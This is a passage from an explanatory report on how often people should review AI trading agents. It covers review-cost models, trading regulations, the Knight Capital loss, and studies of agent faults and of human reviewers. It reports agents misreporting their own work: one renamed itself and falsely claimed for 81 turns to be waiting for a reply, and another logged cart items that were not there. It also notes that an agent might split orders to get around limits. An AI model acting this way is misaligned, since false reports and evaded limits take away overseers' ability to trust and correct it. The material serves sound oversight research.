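The cost calculation should set the maximum interval between reviews, because slow drift may never set off an alarm. For the expert with a risk tolerance of 0.5, this again means a review every seven or eight months, at a cost of about 0.3% of her wealth a year. Adding the fund managers' CUSUM alarm would cost only about 0.03% more a year, with one false alarm every seven years and 0.2% for each extra review. But the alarm takes 41 months to go off, so it would rarely come before the next scheduled review.

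Alarms are more useful for changes that show up quickly, such as a jump in volatility, a position outside its agreed limits, missing data, or several order errors close together. The principal can set each threshold by deciding how many false alarms a year to accept. Dasari's results also suggest setting a minimum gap between alarm reviews and reserving some reviews so that early alarms can't use them all up. Neither limit should apply to emergencies. Yan and colleagues likewise handle critical incidents with an immediate override instead of their rule for ordinary handovers.

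After an alarm, the expert has to decide whether to postpone the next scheduled review. If she has re-estimated all of the machine's inputs, the review can wait a full interval from that point. If she has only corrected a faulty data feed, the review should stay on its original date, because her estimate of p is as old as before.

A robo-adviser should act straight away when a client reports a job loss or a new child. After a market crash, it could check whether she needs cash soon but wait for the scheduled date to ask how much risk she wants to take. She could still change her instructions in the meantime.

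If a vendor might prepare for reviews, the principal can keep a maximum interval and add surprise reviews within it. In the example of the vendor that needs half the value of its work to remain, a one-year maximum works if surprise reviews occur in between at a rate of about 0.6 a year, which makes the average gap nine months. The principal then reviews slightly less often than with regular dates alone, and the machine's inputs are never more than a year old.

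## Do the review intervals used in practice suit AI trading agents?

Trading firms already have to combine scheduled reviews with limits and alarms. In the EU, the main rules for firms that trade by algorithm, known as RTS 6, set separate timing for each kind of check (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016*, 2016).

| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
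| Before every order | Block orders outside set limits on price, value, volume and number of messages |
| After a set number of repeated executions | Disable the trading system automatically until a designated employee re-enables it |
| Within five seconds of a relevant event | Alert the staff who monitor trading in real time |
| By the next trading day | Produce alerts about possible market manipulation |
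| Before every material change | Have a designated person review the change |
| Every year | Assess and validate the algorithms, strategies and controls |

The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the rules call kill functionality. This prevents those orders from trading, but the firm still holds whatever it has already bought.

One purpose of the yearly review is to check the faster controls. The firm has to test whether its limits, alerts and kill function would withstand heavy trading, including twice the highest volume of the past six months. It must also check whether its surveillance system produces too many false alerts or misses real problems.

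In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be errors. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker to review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive to certify every year that they comply. In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing a separate rule that protects the best displayed prices. The proposal would also change Rule 15c3-5, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes those changes as "conforming amendments", so the yearly review would probably remain.

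Clients who receive investment advice usually have a yearly review too. An EU adviser that offers periodic suitability checks must carry them out at least once a year, and more often for some clients and products. In the US, Rule 3a-4 lets providers of managed accounts avoid registering as investment funds. Among other conditions, they must contact each client at least once a year about changes in her finances or goals, and remind her every quarter to report any. The reminder lets her report a change such as a job loss before the yearly conversation.

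### What a yearly interval costs

The approximation for the expert's problem shows how much she would lose by reviewing only as often as the law requires. The table again assumes that the stock's Sharpe ratio moves at random by about 0.2 a year and that each review costs $200.

| Account and risk tolerance | Best interval | Yearly cost at the best interval | Yearly cost with one review a year |
|---|---|---|---|
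| $100,000, θ = 0.5 | 7 to 8 months | $630 | $700 |
| $100,000, θ = 5 | 2 to 3 months | $2,000 | $5,200 |
| $10 million, θ = 0.5 | 3 weeks | $6,300 | $50,200 |

A yearly review is almost as good as the best schedule for a cautious investor with a modest account, but far too infrequent for a large account. In the model of Capponi and colleagues, clients who restate their attitude to risk also do better with more than one review a year.

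In the legal reviews under RTS 6, however, a firm tests whether its algorithms behave as intended, comply with the rules and avoid disrupting the market. An algorithm can pass all of these tests while trading on a forecast that is a year out of date, so the firm needs a separate schedule for reviewing its forecasts.

A yearly deadline does not guarantee a thorough review. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, examined ten trading firms under RTS 6 in 2025. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that the regulator found improvements since 2018 but still saw material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance for market abuse.

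### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In an October 2013 order against the firm, the SEC traced the loss to a faulty software update. Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a software flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. On the server without the new code, the flag still switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the counter that stopped it when an order was complete.

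When the market opened, the eighth server started running Power Peg. It kept sending orders for 212 customer orders after it had filled them. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error on the router, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it, which made the problem worse because those servers then began running Power Peg too.

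Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. The incident would take up less than a thousandth of the trading time between two reviews seven or eight months apart. Even a daily review at a random time would have had only a 12% chance of falling during the incident. Someone would have had to stop the router within six seconds to keep the loss below $1 million at the average rate. RTS 6 allows five seconds for an alert to appear, so a control against this kind of fault has to act without waiting for a person.

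The automatic shutdown after repeated executions is best suited to Knight's fault. Knight's router made about 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders. With a limit of 100 trades per order, the router would have stopped after about 21,000 trades, or 0.5% of the actual number. If losses had fallen in proportion, Knight would have lost about $2.4 million.

Limiting the size of each order the router sent would have done little, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, warns of this weakness in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). When a program splits an order, the firm should apply its limits to the original order as well as to the pieces.

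A yearly review can still establish whether such limits exist and work. In its first case under the market access rule, the SEC found that Knight had not reviewed its controls adequately and fined it $12 million. But inspecting all eight servers after the update was the check most likely to have prevented the loss. The best time for that check depended on when Knight changed its software, so a calculation based on market drift would not have identified it.

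### When the agent changes between reviews

In Liang and colleagues' model, the market drifts but the machine stays the same. A trading agent built on a machine learning model may also change whenever someone retrains it. If a firm uses another company's language model, that company may replace it without any change to the firm's own code.

RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial change. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they keep a strategy but retrain its machine learning components, or when they replace an outside provider. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

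Suppose a firm retrains its model every week, and each retraining randomly moves the estimated probability of a rise up or down by half a percentage point. For the example stock and an investor with θ = 0.5, one change shifts the position by less than 3% of her wealth, which may look too small to test. After a year, the typical net change is 3.6 percentage points. If the estimate has fallen by that much from 0.60, the position has shrunk by about 18% of her wealth. If nothing in the market justifies the change, she has been holding the wrong position even though no single update looked suspicious. The firm should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not only with the previous one.

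Updates also differ from market drift because the firm can often control their timing. It could keep the agent on a fixed version of the language model and switch only after a review. If the provider forces a change, the firm could reduce the agent's limits until it has repeated its tests. Under RTS 6, the firm remains fully responsible for software it buys, and ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend an outside algorithm without the provider's consent.

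ESMA's briefing is not binding. In it, ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor the law behind it, MiFID II, specifically addresses AI, and asks national supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in their yearly self-assessments. AI-based algorithmic trading is also outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, although the scope of that category is reviewed every year.

### Agents in customers' accounts

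RTS 6 binds firms, but an individual investor can also connect an AI agent to her brokerage account. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US House of Representatives, asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended safeguards for this practice, such as limits on funding, positions and order sizes, or procedures for approving trades. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when an investor uses an agent from another company.

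Unlike a periodic review, the funding limit in their letter caps the investor's loss however long she goes without checking. If she has $100,000 and puts $5,000 of it in a separate account for the agent, which cannot borrow or sell short, she can lose at most 5% of her money before the next review. The limit does not improve the agent's decisions, but it makes the review interval less important.

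Trade approval, by contrast, requires a review before every trade. If an agent proposes 20 orders a day and each takes 30 seconds to approve, the investor spends about 42 hours a year on approvals. She may also start approving orders without reading them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and participants reported approving an agent's commands without examining them. For firms, ESMA makes clear that the rules on algorithmic trading still apply to orders a human approves if a program chose the price, timing or quantity.

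Limits are also safer if the agent cannot change or avoid them. ESMA says traders should not be able to get around a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A language-model agent trying to complete its task might also split an order this way, so the broker should enforce the limit on the total, outside the agent's software.

### Faults that begin early

In the expert's model, losses build up only as the machine's inputs become outdated, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions can make a mistake on its first trade.

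To find where such mistakes begin, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions, and identify the original fault in each. The median fault appeared 18% of the way through the run, or around the sixth step of a 33-step task. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had also labelled, the AI model placed the origin earlier than the step they had marked as decisive.

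In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents fail or correct themselves. None of the tasks involved trading.

An agent can abandon its aim while its reports still sound normal. In one example from the paper, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A trading agent could similarly send an order to the wrong place and then report that it was waiting for the order to be filled.

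If faults tend to start early, a principal should check the agent soon after giving it new instructions and less often after that, which reverses the pattern in the expert's model. The early check could be brief. She could ask the agent for its target position, calculate the target herself, and compare both answers with the position the agent holds after its first few trades.

She should take the holdings from the broker's records, not from the agent's own report. In an experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant supervised an agent that was ordering a pizza. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. RTS 6 addresses the equivalent problem in trading by requiring firms to reconcile their own logs with records from exchanges and brokers.

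Wang and colleagues note that when some systems try to correct a fault by returning an agent to an earlier saved state, the agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. A trading agent could place the same orders twice. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was also in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. After stopping a trading agent, the principal should compare its record of orders with the broker's and correct its instructions before letting it resume.

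### When to check a task in several steps

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for deciding when a person should check an agent's work on a multi-step task to minimise the expected time to finish it correctly.

Suppose the user last confirmed step i and will next check step j. The expected time from i to the end has three parts:

1. The time to check the result at step j.
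2. If all steps up to j are correct, the expected time from j to the end.
3. If the first mistake was at step m, the time to inspect the steps up to m, explain the correction, redo steps m to j, and finish the task from there.

The model weights the second and third parts by their probabilities. If each step is correct with probability p, the chance that the first mistake occurs at step m is p^(m−i−1) × (1 − p). A program works backwards from the final step and finds the best next check for each possible starting point. Accuracy can differ between steps, so the checks need not be evenly spaced.

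Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The model for shopping had eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being correct, so an agent would finish without a mistake about a third of the time. Each participant did each type of task twice, once with checks at the calculated points and once with a single check at the end. They also did one extra task that contained no error.

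Checks during the task reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time if the error came early and 2% if it came in the middle, but added 4.5% if it came late. Redoing a step in the shopping task takes 20 seconds. If the first step is wrong, checking only at the end means redoing eight steps, which takes 160 seconds, while a check after the fourth step cuts this to 80. If the last step is wrong, the earlier check only adds time.

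Two of the model's assumptions make it hard to apply to trading. The first is that the user can tell whether each step is right. A wrong item in a shopping cart is easy to recognise, but a trade that loses money may have been a good decision. The second is that the agent can redo a wrong step. A shopping agent can remove an item from the cart before paying, whereas a trading agent that has bought the wrong share has to sell it at the market price. Checks before an order are therefore worth more in trading than the model implies. Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work.

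### Confident reviewers and hidden faults

The schedules calculated by Liang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues assume that a review finds every problem. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people find errors in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that caused an automatic check to fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code contained an error but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

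People fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks and missed it in the other 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed the error as when they fixed it. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 minutes when they had not. This does not prove that longer reviews help people find more errors, because fixing an error also takes time.

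Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden errors, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than other participants. The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work.

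A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants found the hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Better displays may not make human review more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that uses a web browser. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

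### Adjusting the interval for missed faults

The models can be extended to allow for imperfect reviews. Let c be the chance that a review finds an existing fault. If faults arise at random times, the first review comes on average half an interval after the fault. Each review that misses it adds another full interval, and the expected number of misses is 1/c − 1. The average delay before someone finds the fault is therefore

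m × (1/c − ½).

If reviews always succeed, the average delay in finding a fault is half an interval. If they succeed 39% of the time, as they did for hidden errors in the programming experiment, the average delay is about two intervals. An expert who reviews every seven or eight months would then take about 15 months on average to find a fault, instead of less than four.

Suppose that each review costs k, that faults occur at a rate λ, and that each one costs L per unit of time until someone finds it. The total cost per unit of time is k/m + λLm(1/c − ½), which is smallest at

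m = √[k / (λL(1/c − ½))].

For example, an agent might develop a fault every two years on average, and each fault might cost $2,000 a year until it is found. If a review costs $200 and always finds the fault, the best interval between reviews is 7.6 months. If a review finds only 39% of faults, the best interval is 3.8 months. A less reliable reviewer should therefore check more often, if each review has an independent chance of finding the fault.

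That condition may not hold. In the programming experiment, people resolved one hidden error 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. At these rates, the average delay would be 12 review intervals for the hard error and less than one for the easy one. If a reviewer overlooks a fault because she does not understand that part of the agent, she will probably overlook it again at the next review, and reviewing more often will not help.

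Making each review more thorough may be a better use of the principal's time. Under the same formula, spending twice as long on a review is worthwhile if it raises the success rate from 39% to at least 66%. She could also ask a more skilled person to review the agent. With the success rates from the programming experiment, an advanced reviewer would find the average fault as quickly as a beginner who checked more than four times as often.

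These calculations need a value for c that reflects trading, and a reviewer's confidence is a poor estimate of it. A firm could measure c by planting known faults in a test copy of the agent, such as an outdated price feed or a position limit with an extra zero, and counting how many its reviewers find. RTS 6 already requires firms to keep a test environment separate from live trading, so they could run this test without risking money.
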